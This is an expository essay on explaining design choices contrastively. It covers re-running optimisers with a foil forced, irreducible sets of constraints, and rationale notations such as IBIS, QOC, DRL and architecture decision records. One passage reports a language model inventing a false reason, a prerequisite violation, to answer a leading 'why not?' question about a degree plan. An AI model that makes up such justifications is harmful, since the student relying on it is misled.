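Suppose an optimisation program chose the design. Let *F* be the set of allowed designs, *f*(*x*) the cost of design *x*, and *x*\* the cheapest design in *F*. If someone asks why the program chose *x*\* rather than a foil with some feature *Q*, such as being made of steel, we can answer directly by adding *Q* as a requirement and running the program again.

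If no design in *F* has *Q*, the answer is a smallest set of constraints that excludes it. Otherwise the program returns *x*_Q, the cheapest allowed design that has *Q*, and the answer is the extra cost, *f*(*x*_Q) − *f*(*x*\*). The extra cost can't be negative, because *x*_Q was in *F* from the start and *x*\* is the cheapest design there. (This assumes an exact optimiser; a search that doesn't guarantee the best design may find a better one when we force the foil.)

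For the bracket, this gives the same two answers as comparing the materials by hand. Requiring steel leaves no allowed design, because a steel bracket would exceed the mass limit by 1.4 kg. Requiring titanium adds 122 euros to the cost.

Running the program again with only the material forced is fairer than swapping the material in the finished design, because the program can adjust everything else to suit the new material. In Ashby's calculation for a rod under load, for example, the required thickness depends on the material. An aluminium rod remade in steel at the same thickness would be stronger than necessary and heavier than a rod designed for steel.

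We can also find the mass limits at which the choice changes. As the limit rises from zero, each material becomes available once the limit reaches its mass, which is 0.9 kg for titanium, 1.2 kg for aluminium and 2.9 kg for steel. Each is cheaper than the one before, so the choice changes every time.

| Mass limit (kg) | Allowed materials | Choice | Cost (euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.9 | None | None | – |
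| 0.9 to below 1.2 | Titanium | Titanium | 140 |
| 1.2 to below 2.9 | Titanium, aluminium | Aluminium | 18 |
| 2.9 and above | All three | Steel | 9 |

The actual limit of 1.5 kg is much closer to the point where titanium would replace aluminium than to the point where steel would. Lowering the limit by just over 0.3 kg would require titanium and add 122 euros to the cost of each bracket, while raising it by 1.4 kg would allow steel and save only 9 euros.

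A material has its own range only if it is cheaper than every lighter one. If a supplier offered the titanium bracket for 15 euros, aluminium would drop out of the table. Titanium would then be the choice from 0.9 kg up to 2.9 kg, and steel from 2.9 kg up.

### Finding the constraints that exclude a foil

With three materials, it is easy to see which constraint excludes steel. In larger problems, several constraints may exclude a foil only in combination. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a program that plans a six-semester computing degree, starting in autumn. The program puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and a student asks why it isn't in semester 4.

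No single rule forbids this, but Operating Systems Programming is compulsory, runs only in autumn, and requires one of two other courses first. Both run only in spring and require Programming Fundamentals. A student who took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4 could take one of these courses in semester 6 at the earliest, and would need a seventh semester for Operating Systems Programming.

The constraints in this explanation form an irreducible infeasible subsystem. They can't all hold together with the student's request, but if we drop any one of them, the rest can. An irreducible set may not be the smallest one. Suppose the bracket will be out in the rain, and the specification requires a coating on steel parts exposed to rain but forbids one on the bracket. These two rules exclude steel only when combined, while the mass limit excludes it by itself. The pair of coating rules and the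 mass limit are therefore both irreducible sets, but the mass limit is the smaller set because it has only one constraint.

The smallest set gives the shortest explanation, but it may not cover every obstacle. For example, even if the customer raised the limit to 3 kg, the coating rules would still exclude steel. The number of irreducible sets can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, and finding the smallest takes a lot of computation. Lera-Leri and colleagues use a commercial solver that quickly finds one irreducible set, which is usually the smallest, according to their earlier tests.

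*Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) forces the foil in the same way to explain schedules for satellites that photograph the Earth. If a customer's order is missing from the schedule, the program requires the order to be included and solves again. If that is impossible, it tries removing the constraints one at a time. It discards a constraint if the problem is still impossible without it, and keeps it otherwise.

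Khan describes the remaining rules as the smallest set that blocks the order, but the procedure guarantees only an irreducible set, in which every rule is needed to block the order. In the bracket example, the result depends on which rule the program tests first. If it starts with the mass limit, it discards that rule because the two coating rules still exclude steel, and those two rules remain. If it starts with a coating rule, only the mass limit remains.

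There may also be several ways to achieve a foil, each blocked for a different reason. Khan tested his method on a schedule with three satellites, ten orders and one ground station, in Svalbard. Two of the satellites never pass within range of the station, so they can't send pictures down. The third can, but it had only 1.6 gigabytes of free storage and each order needed 1.8. Seven of the orders were impossible. For three of these, the third satellite and at least one of the others could have taken the picture, so a full explanation has to mention both the missing downlink and the shortage of storage. Fixing either problem would have made the order possible.

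Khan compared his explanations with those of a simpler program that inspects the finished schedule and reports what blocks the most promising opportunity to take the picture. For all three of these orders, the program reported only the missing downlink. For two others, it reported the missing downlink when the only obstacle was storage. An operator who believed it might have paid for an unnecessary ground station contact. The comparison is biased towards Khan's method because he built both the test case and the simpler program, and he used his own method's output as the correct answer.

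He also proposes a way to find what would have to change to admit the foil. The operator lists what could change, such as the permitted cloud cover or the number of ground station contacts, and gives each change a penalty. The program then looks for the combination with the lowest total penalty that makes the order possible. For the steel bracket without the coating rules, if only the limit could change, the answer would be to raise it by 1.4 kg. The engineer would then choose steel because it is the cheapest material, but in general an option that becomes possible may still not be the best one.

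### Foils that are allowed but worse, or just as good

When an order is possible but would make the schedule worse, Khan reports the loss in value and the orders it would displace. Lera-Leri and colleagues avoid numerical comparisons because research on explanation suggests that people don't like them. They instead add a constraint that the new solution must be at least as good as the original, which makes a worse foil impossible, and then look for an irreducible set as before.

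An engineer deciding about a bracket would probably rather be told the figure of 122 euros than the set of constraints. In a project with hundreds of linked tasks, however, the set of constraints shows what causes a delay, which "two days later" doesn't.

The foil may also be just as good as the actual design. In the degree example, the student could take Programming Fundamentals in semester 3 without breaking any rule or losing anything. The correct answer to "why not semester 3?" is that the program happened to return one of several equally good plans. Lera-Leri and colleagues put this question to a language model, giving it only the plan and the data. It replied that semester 3 would violate the prerequisites of other courses, which is false. They attribute this to such models' tendency to accept a question's premise. One example can't show how often this happens, but the mistake is easy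 to make because "why not?" suggests that there is a reason. An optimiser that solved the problem again with the course forced into semester 3 would find an equally good plan.

### What people ask about plans, and what satisfies them

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues studied the questions people ask about automatically generated plans and how people react to answers that force the foil. They first showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive forms. The most common form, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a certain action rather than leaving it out. The researchers supplied the "rather than" when they sorted the questions, so the result doesn't show that people usually state a foil.

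They then built a system that lets a user choose a question, adds the foil to the planning problem as a constraint and runs the planner again. The user sees the new plan beside the original and can then ask about either. To test it, they randomly split volunteers into two groups of ten and asked them to imagine working in a warehouse where two robots put pallets on shelves. One group saw the changed actions in colour and the costs of the two plans highlighted. The other group had to compare the plans unaided.

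Miller complains that many systems give one full explanation of the fact and another of the foil, leaving the user to find the difference. Krarup and colleagues' volunteers seemed to prefer having the differences highlighted. On a questionnaire about how satisfying the explanations were, the median answer was "somewhat agree" in the group with highlighting and "neutral" in the other. The group with highlighting also asked more questions, an average of 5.1 per person against 3.7.

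Krarup and colleagues report a p-value of about one in ten million, which overstates the evidence. With 20 people and the test result they give, that p-value is possible only if they counted every answer on the questionnaire as a separate observation, but answers from the same person tend to be similar. The questionnaire also measured whether people felt they understood the plan, not whether they did.

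Some volunteers in the group with highlighting still wanted to know the logic behind particular actions. The coloured comparison showed them what would change if the planner had to include the foil, but not which constraints caused the change.

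## Notations for recording alternatives and arguments

An optimiser can force a foil into the design and solve the problem again only if it has a model of the constraints and costs. Most design decisions have no such model, so a later reader depends on what the designers wrote down. Researchers and engineers have proposed several formats for these records since 1970. Some have a place for every rejected alternative and the case against it, while others cover only the choice and its consequences.

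The aluminium bracket is a convenient test of these formats because we already know the answers: steel was too heavy and titanium too expensive.

### Issues, positions and arguments

Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel introduced the issue-based information system (IBIS) in 1970. Despite its name, IBIS is a method for structuring debate, not a computer system. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues write in *Making Argumentation Serve Design* that Rittel was the first to advocate documenting rationale systematically as part of design.

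Rittel did so because of his view of design problems. Herbert Simon had described design as a search through a space of possible states, an idea close to Shaw's design space. Rittel and Melvin Webber objected that planning problems are "wicked". As Horner and Atwood (2006) summarise it in *Design Rationale: The Rationale and the Barriers*, a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, no definitive measure of success and no rule for when to stop working on it. Each one is unique in some respects, and nobody can list all its possible solutions.

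People can also explain a wicked problem in different ways, and their explanation determines which solutions they consider. For example, a planner who blames a city's traffic jams on narrow roads will propose wider ones, while a planner who blames slow buses will propose bus lanes. The planners disagree about what needs fixing, so comparing the costs of their proposals won't settle the matter. Fischer and colleagues write that Rittel saw no objective criteria for ending such disagreements and regarded the decisions as matters of judgement and politics. He therefore rejected most design theorists' attempts to automate design reasoning and tried to help people argue better.

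Deciding how heavy the whole machine may be, and what the customer would give up to make it lighter, could be a wicked problem, but choosing the bracket's material is not one once somebody has set the mass limit and agreed to minimise cost.

In IBIS, an issue is a question that people debate, a position is a proposed answer, and an argument is a statement for or against a position. The resolution states which positions the group accepts and which it rejects. The bracket decision might look like this:

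- Issue: Which material should we use for the bracket?
  - Position: steel
    - For: it costs only 9 euros.
    - Against: it weighs 2.9 kg, and the limit is 1.5 kg.
  - Position: aluminium
    - For: it weighs 1.2 kg, which is within the limit.
    - Against: it costs twice as much as steel.
  - Position: titanium
    - For: it weighs only 0.9 kg.
    - Against: it costs 140 euros.
- Resolution: accept aluminium, reject steel and titanium.

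A reader can answer both contrastive questions from this record, but she has to work out part of the answer herself. Each argument belongs to a single position, so to find out why the engineer chose aluminium rather than steel, she has to compare two lists. Mass favours aluminium and cost favours steel, and the notation doesn't mark which difference decided the choice. Here she can tell it was mass, because the argument against steel uses the word "limit". If that argument had been "it is heavier than aluminium", she couldn't tell whether the extra mass ruled steel out or the engineer merely thought the lower cost wasn't worth it.

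Each of the two rejected positions in the example has its own counterargument. That is likely whenever people debate an issue, but the definition of a resolution doesn't require it, so a group can drop a position that nobody argued against.

The positions on an issue can be compatible. A group that debates how to protect a steel part from rust could accept both paint and a drainage hole. Anyone who later asks "why the paint rather than the hole?" wrongly assumes that the group chose between them.

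A project soon has many issues, and IBIS links them to one another. The original links included "more general than", "similar to", "replaces" and "temporal successor of". In Fischer and colleagues' kitchen design example, the links connect questions such as where to put the sink, the stove and the doors. *HCI in the software process* presents IBIS as a hierarchy that grows from one root issue, but Fischer and colleagues describe the maps people produced as dense, tangled networks. In gIBIS, a later graphical version, designers can browse the network on a screen, and every link has a label, such as "responds to" between a position and an issue.

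Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, argued in 1979 that IBIS leaves out two kinds of information that designers need. First, the answer to one issue often depends on the answer to another, and IBIS has no link to represent this. Second, IBIS covers only the questions that people debate, although other questions can influence the outcome. For example, the customer set the bracket's mass limit and the engineers never discussed it, so it wouldn't appear as an issue, yet the whole case against steel depends on it.

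McCall's method, the Procedural Hierarchy of Issues (PHI), counts every design question as an issue, whether or not anyone debates it. It replaces the old links with a relation called "serving". Issue A serves issue B if and only if resolving A influences how B is resolved. For example, "How heavy may the bracket be?" serves "Which material should we use?"

PHI's links between issues make it much easier to see when to reopen a decision. If the customer raises the limit, an engineer using PHI can start from that issue and follow the links to every decision it influences. With an IBIS record, she would have to search the arguments for mentions of the limit. Neither method helps when the change involves something nobody recorded as an issue, such as a new titanium supplier, unless she happens to read the argument about the price of titanium.

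Researchers at the University of Colorado also tried to connect PHI to a drawing program for kitchens. If a drawing broke a design rule, the program warned the designer, who could then read the arguments behind the rule. A designer who had a good reason to break the rule could check whether those arguments applied to this kitchen.

Horner and Atwood point out that if every problem is unique, as Rittel held, the arguments from one project may be of little use in another. They think a record can still help people who work on the same design at different times, since a later maintainer may see the problem differently from the original designers.

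### Questions, options and criteria

An IBIS record preserves the order in which people raised and settled issues. MacLean and colleagues proposed a notation called Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC), which records how the options compare but not the history of the discussion. An analyst looks back over the design work and sets out the main questions, the options for each and the criteria for judging them, whether or not anyone asked the questions in that form during a meeting.

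The analyst draws a solid line from an option to each criterion it does well on and a dashed line to each one it does badly on, then puts a box around the best option. In the table below, for the question "which material should we use for the bracket?", a plus stands for a solid line and a minus for a dashed one.

| Criterion | Steel | Aluminium (chosen) | Titanium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighs at most 1.5 kg | − | + | + |
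| Costs little | + | + | − |

To answer a contrastive question, a reader looks for a row in which the two options have different marks, which is Lipton's difference account in table form. The marks for steel and aluminium differ only on mass, and those for titanium and aluminium differ only on cost, so each rejected option was rejected for a different reason.

The result is this neat only because aluminium has a plus for cost. It costs twice as much as steel, so another analyst might have given it a minus. Aluminium and titanium would then have identical marks, and the table would give no reason to choose between them. It would not show the 122-euro difference in their cost, because a line can only be solid or dashed.

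If aluminium had a minus for cost, it would differ from steel on two criteria, with one favouring each material. A reader could then explain the choice only if she knew which criterion mattered more, and QOC has no way of showing that. *HCI in the software process* gives the example of a screen designer who can present a set of actions as buttons or in a menu. Buttons are always visible, and a menu takes up less space. Each option has one point in its favour and one against, so the lines don't show which to choose.

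QOC also has no separate symbol for a constraint. The mass limit rules out steel, while titanium is allowed but expensive, yet QOC marks each failure with a dashed line. Someone who reads steel's excess mass as an ordinary disadvantage might wrongly think a low enough price could make up for it.

Careful wording of the criteria prevents some of these mistakes. Analysts who use QOC start from general criteria and then make them specific to the design. In the screen example, the general criterion "visibility" becomes the requirement that the screen display all possible actions at all times. For the bracket, "lightness" becomes "weighs at most 1.5 kg". If the analyst stops at "lightness", a reader will not learn that there was a weight limit.

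A question has to be broad enough to cover much of the design space but specific enough for the analyst to identify a range of options. If the question about the bracket had been "which metal should we use?", the analysis would contain no answer to "why aluminium rather than a carbon-fibre composite?"

When the new supplier offers titanium for 15 euros, a reader of the QOC table knows that cost was the objection and that she should recheck the price. To judge whether 15 euros is low enough, she still has to find out what the aluminium bracket costs. The table is more useful than a note that somebody rejected titanium, but less useful than a line giving both prices.

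### Claims that people can dispute

The Decision Representation Language (DRL) has a larger vocabulary. Lee (1989), in *Decision Representation Language (DRL) and Its Support Environment*, builds it mainly from goals, alternatives and claims. Goals correspond to QOC's criteria, and alternatives to its options. Where QOC draws a solid or dashed line between an option and a criterion, DRL has a claim that the alternative helps to achieve the goal, and people can support, deny or qualify that claim like any other. Lee doesn't distinguish facts from claims, because supposed facts have often turned out to be wrong.

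For the bracket, "aluminium keeps us within the mass limit" would be a claim. The engineer could support it with the claim that the finished bracket weighs 1.2 kg, and support that with a claim about the load. If the customer later asked for a stronger bracket, someone could attach an objection to the claim about the load, and a reader could follow the links from that claim to the choice of material.

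Lee's design also shows which alternatives have not been checked against which goals, information that most records lack. When somebody adds an alternative, the software links it to every existing goal and marks each link "unevaluated" until someone argues for or against it. The engineer who chose aluminium stopped examining steel when he saw how heavy it was, and never checked whether it would rust. If resistance to rust had been one of his goals, the link between that goal and steel would still be marked "unevaluated". If the mass limit were later raised, another engineer could see that the recorded objection to steel no longer applied, but that its resistance to rust still had to be checked.

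A designer can also make an alternative conditional on another decision. In one of Lee's examples, MacOS is an option only if the team chooses Macintosh hardware. If the team changes its mind about the hardware, the software can pass the change on to the decisions that depend on it. A group can also keep several viewpoints side by side, such as the same goals with different weights, which is one of the features missing from QOC.

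In *What's in Design Rationale?*, Lee and Lai (1991) considered DRL the most expressive of the notations then available, though DRL was their own language. *HCI in the software process* warns, however, that a more complex vocabulary may be too difficult to use in practice. Some of the theory behind DRL was also unfinished. Lee wanted the software to work out how plausible a claim is from the claims for and against it, but he thought the assumptions behind the established methods were seldom true in real decisions. He was willing to leave this judgement to the users if necessary.

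### Architecture decision records

Many software teams have chosen a much simpler format. In 2011 Michael Nygard proposed the architecture decision record (ADR), a text file of one or two pages that the team keeps beside its code. *Architecture Decision Record*, an article on the software author Martin Fowler's website, credits Nygard with the name but not with the idea of a decision log. Jeff Tyree and Art Akerman, for example, had published a longer template in 2005.

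Cognitect's template has five parts: a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. The context describes the forces that the team has to balance, in neutral language. The decision is the team's response, in full sentences that begin "We will". Under consequences, the team lists everything that follows from the decision, including the drawbacks. If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded, with a reference to the new one. The bracket record could read:

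> *Title:* Aluminium for the bracket
>
> *Context:* The customer limits the bracket to 1.5 kg. Within that limit we want the lowest cost.
>
> *Decision:* We will make the bracket from aluminium.
>
> *Status:* Accepted.
>
> *Consequences:* Each bracket will weigh 1.2 kg and cost 18 euros. We will have 0.3 kg to spare if the load increases.

This record is complete by the template's standard, because the template has no section for alternatives. But it doesn't mention steel or titanium, so a reader can't use it alone to explain why the engineer preferred aluminium to either. The reader could design a steel bracket herself and find that it is too heavy, but she couldn't calculate whether the engineer ever considered titanium.

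An author can still mention alternatives under one of the existing headings. Cognitect's proposal is an ADR, and its context section includes the argument that nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date, so a reader can explain why the company chose short records rather than one long one. *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) gives an example from an app that needs data about food. The context section names two options, building a local database and using an outside service. The decision section explains that the service avoids the work of building and maintaining the database, and this single reason is enough because only one option was rejected.

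According to Cognitect, changes in a project's context will make it clear when to change an old decision. This works for the bracket's mass limit, which is in the context section, but not for the price of titanium, because an author with no reason to mention titanium would have no reason to mention its price.

The Markdown version, MADR, has a section for the alternatives. When the project began in 2017, the name stood for "Markdown Architectural Decision Records". The developers changed "Architectural" to "Any" in version 3.0 because people can use the template for any kind of decision. Co-creator Olaf Zimmermann explains the sections in *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (2022). An update of March 2026 adds a version in YAML, a text format that programs can process more easily.

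The template requires a title, the context and problem, the options considered, and the outcome with a justification. Everything else is optional, and the project's repository includes a shorter file with only the required parts. The bracket record below has the required parts, followed by two optional sections.

> *Title:* Use aluminium for the bracket
>
> *Context and problem statement:* Which material should we use for the bracket? It may weigh at most 1.5 kg, and we want the lowest cost.
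>
> *Considered options:* Aluminium, steel, titanium.
>
> *Decision outcome:* Chosen option: aluminium, because it is the cheapest option within the mass limit.
>
> *Pros and cons of the options:*
> - Aluminium: good, because it weighs 1.2 kg; neutral, because it costs 18 euros.
> - Steel: good, because it costs 9 euros; bad, because it weighs 2.9 kg.
> - Titanium: good, because it weighs 0.9 kg; bad, because it costs 140 euros.
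>
> *More information:* We will revisit this decision if the mass limit changes or if titanium costs less than 18 euros.

The required parts show that the engineer considered titanium and rejected it. From the justification, a reader can also work out that each rejected material was either too heavy or too expensive, but she needs the optional list of pros and cons to see which problem applied to which material. A record made with the short version therefore gives one reason for the choice and no separate reason against each alternative. The note on when to revisit the decision is also optional, although the template suggests it.

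The template's own examples have this form. In one on the project's page, *Markdown Any Decision Records*, a team choosing a tool for writing software tests picks JUnit5 because it is a standard framework and the features of the two alternatives, Hamcrest and AssertJ, don't outweigh the drawback of adding another dependency. It is reasonable to give one reason for rejecting both, since either would add a dependency. But the record doesn't name the features, so if AssertJ gained an important one, a reader couldn't tell whether the team had already taken it into account.

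Zimmermann's example is about how to divide a system into parts. The team chooses layers over two other patterns, "pipes-and-filters" and "workflow", because the system doesn't suggest an organisation by data flow or control flow. This is written as a single reason, but readers who know the patterns, or look them up, can probably split it in two, with data flow as the objection to pipes-and-filters and control flow as the objection to workflow.

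He also advises listing only options that solve the stated problem and are at the same level of abstraction, so a team shouldn't compare a technology with a particular product. He has seen teams list pseudo-alternatives, and says they don't help. Khalifa's account of proper foils suggests why. If nobody could reasonably have expected the bracket to be gold, nobody will need a reason for rejecting gold.

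MADR records can have the status "rejected" as well as "accepted" or "superseded", so a team can keep a record of a proposal it turned down as a whole. Cognitect's list has no status for this. Another optional section, "confirmation", describes how somebody will check that the finished design follows the decision. For the bracket, somebody could simply weigh the first one.

How much of this a team needs depends on the decision. Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, attribute the popularity of Nygard's format in agile teams to its ease of adoption, but they consider it less suitable for decisions of medium or high complexity. Zimmermann helped create the main rival format and may favor it, but the bracket example supports their view, since even a choice among three materials needs a fuller record than Nygard's five headings prompt an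 author to write.

### An experiment with two templates

Nogueira and colleagues set out to find the best ADR template by experiment. They knew of no earlier study that compared ADR templates. Two of the researchers, each with more than four years of industry experience in software architecture, first scored five templates on a scale from 0 to 1. MADR scored highest at 0.900, followed by Nygard's template at 0.868, a template that fits the decision into a single sentence at 0.779, Tyree and Akerman's at 0.761, and arc42, which is meant for documenting a whole architecture, at 0.370.

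They then tested the top two on 33 undergraduates in a software architecture course. In two sessions a week apart, the students documented first a decision about how a system should communicate with an outside service, then the selection of the Postgres database. Seventeen students used Nygard's template first and MADR second, and the other 16 used them in the opposite order. This crossover design lets researchers compare each student's results on the two templates.

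The researchers combined three sets of measures into an overall score:

| What they wanted to measure | How they measured it | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension | Whether the student could identify the template's fields for the decision, context and consequences | 0.15 |
| Usability | Writing time, number of times the student consulted the help material, and how objective the student found the template | 0.50 |
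| Ease of adoption | How strongly the student would recommend the template, from 0 to 10 | 0.35 |

(The article gives the weight for usability as 0.30 in one place and 0.50 in another. Only 0.50 makes the weights add up to 1, and it also fits the scores.)

Nygard's template had a median score of about 0.8, compared with about 0.7 for MADR, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). The researchers estimate a probability of about 82 percent that a student would score higher with Nygard's template, which is a large effect.

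The scoring favoured the shorter template, though. Half the score depended on usability, where students gained points for finishing quickly and rarely looking things up. The comprehension measure covered the decision, the context and the consequences, which are three of Nygard's headings, and students got no credit for listing alternatives. They could therefore spend time on MADR's main addition without earning any points for it. The article gives only the students' combined score, so it isn't clear how much of the gap came from writing time.

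The measures also cover only the people who filled in the template. Nobody asked a second group to work out from the finished records why the writers had chosen one option rather than another, or whether a change in circumstances should reopen the decision. The students had already discussed both decisions in class, so they had less need than a working team to find the alternatives and think through the reasons.

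The students' written comments are more favourable to MADR than the scores are. One student thought it explained the reasons for a decision more clearly because it contained more information. Another said its extra topics prevented ambiguity. Students who preferred Nygard's template called it more direct and faster to fill in, and one would use it for daily tasks. One student liked both, and would choose Nygard's for small projects and MADR for larger ones or for presentations to management.

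Nogueira and colleagues conclude that teams should match the template to their project and the time they have. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that beginners find Nygard's template easier to complete. The evidence for the claim that MADR preserves the reasons better is the opinion of some of the students and the fact that MADR has a place to record reasons.

### Design choices in the EU's AI Act

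The European Union's AI Act will make recording the reasons for a design a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, who must draw up technical documentation. In the text online in May 2026, the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this documentation to include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Providers must also describe what the system is designed to optimise for and any trade-offs they made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements.

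These items cover much of what a design rationale contains. What a system optimises for is a criterion, and a written list of assumptions would help a later reader see when a decision needs to be reconsidered. But the annex doesn't mention rejected alternatives. A description of a trade-off usually implies another option, such as a more accurate model whose output is harder to interpret. For other design choices, a provider could apparently meet the wording with a record like the first ADR for the bracket, which gives a reason for aluminium but doesn't mention steel or titanium.

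The annex also requires a description of relevant changes to the system over its lifetime. That item doesn't mention the reasons for the changes, although a change to a key design choice would presumably need a new rationale.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

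## Reasons that moved the designer and reasons found afterwards

A design record might include the sentence "aluminium is the cheapest option within the mass limit." The engineer may have chosen aluminium for that reason, or he may have chosen it for another reason and a colleague noticed this one later. Reasons that led to the choice are historical rationale, and reasons that someone works out afterwards are reconstructed rationale. The wording is the same in both cases, and a reconstruction can turn out to match the history.

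### Three meanings of "why"

Suppose the bracket needs a spacer, a short piece of metal that holds it away from the frame. The prototype is due on Friday, so the engineer takes a leftover hollow spacer from the stockroom. A month later, a colleague compares it with two solid catalogue spacers that would also carry the load. The hollow one weighs 40 grams, and the solid ones weigh 55 and 70.

Someone who asks "why the hollow spacer rather than a solid one?" could be asking for any of three things:

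- What led the engineer to choose it? It was in stock and the solid ones weren't.
- What speaks for it? It is at least 15 grams lighter.
- What makes it perform as it does? The metal in a tube is further from the centre line than in a solid rod, so a tube needs less metal to resist buckling under the same load.

The weight is a good reason to keep the spacer, but it did not influence the choice. If the stockroom had held only the 70-gram spacer, the engineer would have used that.

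Availability can be a good reason for a design choice. Parnas and Clements describe developers who reuse software from another project because it is good enough and saves effort, although they would have written something different if they had worked from the requirements alone. The saved effort both motivates and justifies their choice. But a reason of this kind may be temporary. Once the stockroom runs out of hollow spacers, availability is no longer a reason to use them, though their low weight still is.

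McCall, who developed the PHI method, gives an example in *Critical Conversations* (2010), an account of three decades of building software for design rationale. His team wanted to add three-dimensional drawing to a program for linked texts, and the obvious plan was to buy or build a separate graphics system. He had begun to do this when he realised that the program's existing code for networks of text could also store drawings, which would let users link a discussion to any object in a drawing. After the team adopted this design, they found that it also made it easy to offer a catalogue of reusable building parts, an idea they had never considered. The catalogue is therefore an advantage of the design that can't have led the team to choose it.

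A designer can also have a reason for a choice without knowing what makes the choice a good one. When Fischer and colleagues tested their kitchen design program, a user wanted to know why the building code requires an entrance at least 36 inches wide. "The code requires it" may be a true and complete account of how an entrance came to be 36 inches wide, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with a narrower one.

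### Following the debate or analysing the options

McCall distinguishes two kinds of rationale record. A process-oriented record shows the order of events, such as who raised an objection in reply to which proposal. A structure-oriented record shows only logical relations, such as which statements count against which option. IBIS in its original form is process-oriented, and QOC is structure-oriented.

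QOC deliberately leaves out the history. MacLean and colleagues regard the analysis as a second product of the design work that somebody has to construct alongside the artefact. Dutoit, McCall and colleagues, in *Rationale Management in Software Engineering*, describe QOC a little differently, as reconstructing the rationale after the decisions. The timing matters because designers who analyse their choices while still working can change them, whereas afterwards they can use the analysis only to defend or criticise what they chose.

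A structure-oriented record usually takes more work, because somebody has to edit the discussion to bring out its logic and remove its chronology. "Questions, Options, and Criteria" argues that the clearer result is worth the time. McCall thinks the editing removes something valuable, because in his projects new options often came out of criticism of old ones.

He gives the example of a team choosing the technology for an educational web game about exploring Mars. Someone proposed Flash, which ran in 98 percent of browsers. Someone else objected that Flash couldn't use the computer's graphics processor for three-dimensional graphics, and suggested Java, which could. A QOC table would list Flash and Java side by side, as if the team had begun with both. It could still show that Java was better for graphics, so if the team chose Java, a reader could answer "why Java rather than Flash?" But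 she couldn't tell that Java was suggested to fix one particular fault in Flash. Knowing this might make her wonder whether anyone had looked for a third technology.

McCall admits that his own records had the same defect. When an objection contained a new proposal, his team cut the proposal out of the objection and filed it as a separate answer to the issue. Later readers got the impression that people had thought of every option at the start and used arguments only to judge them. So a method that is process-oriented in theory can still produce a misleading history if it has no link to show that an objection led to a new idea. McCall wants rationale methods to add such a link.

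He also wants the record to continue after the planning stage. In 1982, people trying an early prototype of his text program kept pointing at passages on the screen and asking how to find the information linked to them. The designers, who had expected them to type queries, added a way to place the cursor on a passage and press Enter, and every user soon preferred it. Planning notes couldn't have contained the reason for this feature, because nobody knew it until people used the program.

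McCall mainly wants to help designers have better ideas, and his evidence is experience from his own projects. He doesn't compare teams that kept process records with teams that kept structured ones. His examples are good evidence that the order of a discussion carries information, but they don't show how often a later engineer needs that information.

### Decisions made without conscious reasoning

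Even a team that tried to record everything would miss some of the history. Fischer and colleagues argue that a complete account of the reasoning behind a design is impossible, because designers make some decisions implicitly while they draw or build, and the reasoning isn't available to conscious thought. (They don't think a complete account would be desirable either, since many decisions are trivial and recording them would take too much time from the design work.)

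Their argument grew out of a series of attempts to record the reasoning of design students. In 1985 McCall taught two classes of about 20 students, who had to design a neighbourhood shopping centre and record their rationale in PHI form. This worked well until they started drawing the buildings. After that it was practically impossible to get them to keep recording their rationale.

The problem might have been the teacher or the project, so two other students, who didn't know what the researchers suspected, documented a housing design class taught by a well-known architect. They produced 175 pages on the work of a group of five, but these records also stopped soon after the drawing began. The observers said the group had become unable or unwilling to talk to them.

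McCall then videotaped students who thought aloud while designing. The researchers closely analysed one project, a house that took a student ten weeks, and compared what he said and drew with the structures of PHI. Before seeing the tapes, the student claimed that he wouldn't be able to think in PHI form while designing. The analysis found that he had been doing so, and when he watched the tapes he agreed and was very surprised.

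Fischer and colleagues explain this with a theory by Donald Schön, who studied how professionals work. Schön held that designers can't act intuitively and reflect at the same time, so they alternate between the two, usually stopping to reflect when something unexpected happens. A student who is busy drawing can't also observe how he decides what to draw.

The tapes support only part of the argument. They show that a designer can be wrong about his own reasoning, which is a good reason to distrust interviews held after a project. But the researchers found that reasoning in the recording, so it can be recovered even when the designer is unaware of it. The recording covers only one student, who was talking aloud, and it would still miss any decision he neither mentioned nor drew.

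Recording can also interfere with the work. McCall recalls a talented student who thought aloud for six weeks while designing the form of a building. The student felt that thinking aloud had spoiled his ability to design, so he abandoned the design the researchers had recorded in detail and did the whole thing again over a weekend without recording anything.

Horner and Atwood add that designers can't analyse every possible issue. If nobody compared the hollow spacer with a plastic one, even a perfect recording of the engineer's thoughts would contain no reason for preferring the hollow one. These arguments rule out a complete history, but not a record of the reasons the designer does know, such as "it was in stock".

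### Writing as if the process had been rational

Parnas and Clements accept that the history of a design is untidy, but recommend writing most of the documentation as if it were tidy. Their ideal is for developers to derive a program from its requirements in the way that a published proof derives a theorem from axioms. They think no system has ever been developed like this. Customers don't know exactly what they want, and developers discover many details only as they build. When a discovery invalidates the design, developers go back but try to save as much finished work as they can, so the result may be something nobody would have designed from the beginning. Some designers also bring a favourite idea to a project, or even take on the project to try the idea out.

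They advise designers to follow the ideal process as closely as possible and to produce the documents it would have produced. If information is missing, the designers note the gap and proceed on the assumption that this part will change. If they find an error, they correct it and every later document that depends on it. When somebody changes the design after delivery, the documents should look as if the change had been part of the original.

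They defend this by comparing it with mathematics. Mathematicians usually publish a proof very different from the first one they found, because readers care whether the theorem is true, not how somebody discovered it. Readers of software documentation likewise want to understand the program rather than relive its development.

The comparison with a proof works well for claims that a reader can check. If the document states that the bracket weighs 1.2 kg and the limit is 1.5 kg, it doesn't matter when the engineer first did the calculation. The comparison works less well for the choice between options. Whether a material is "the cheapest material within the limit" depends on which materials the engineer compared and what they cost at the time, whereas a proof's validity doesn't depend on what other proofs exist.

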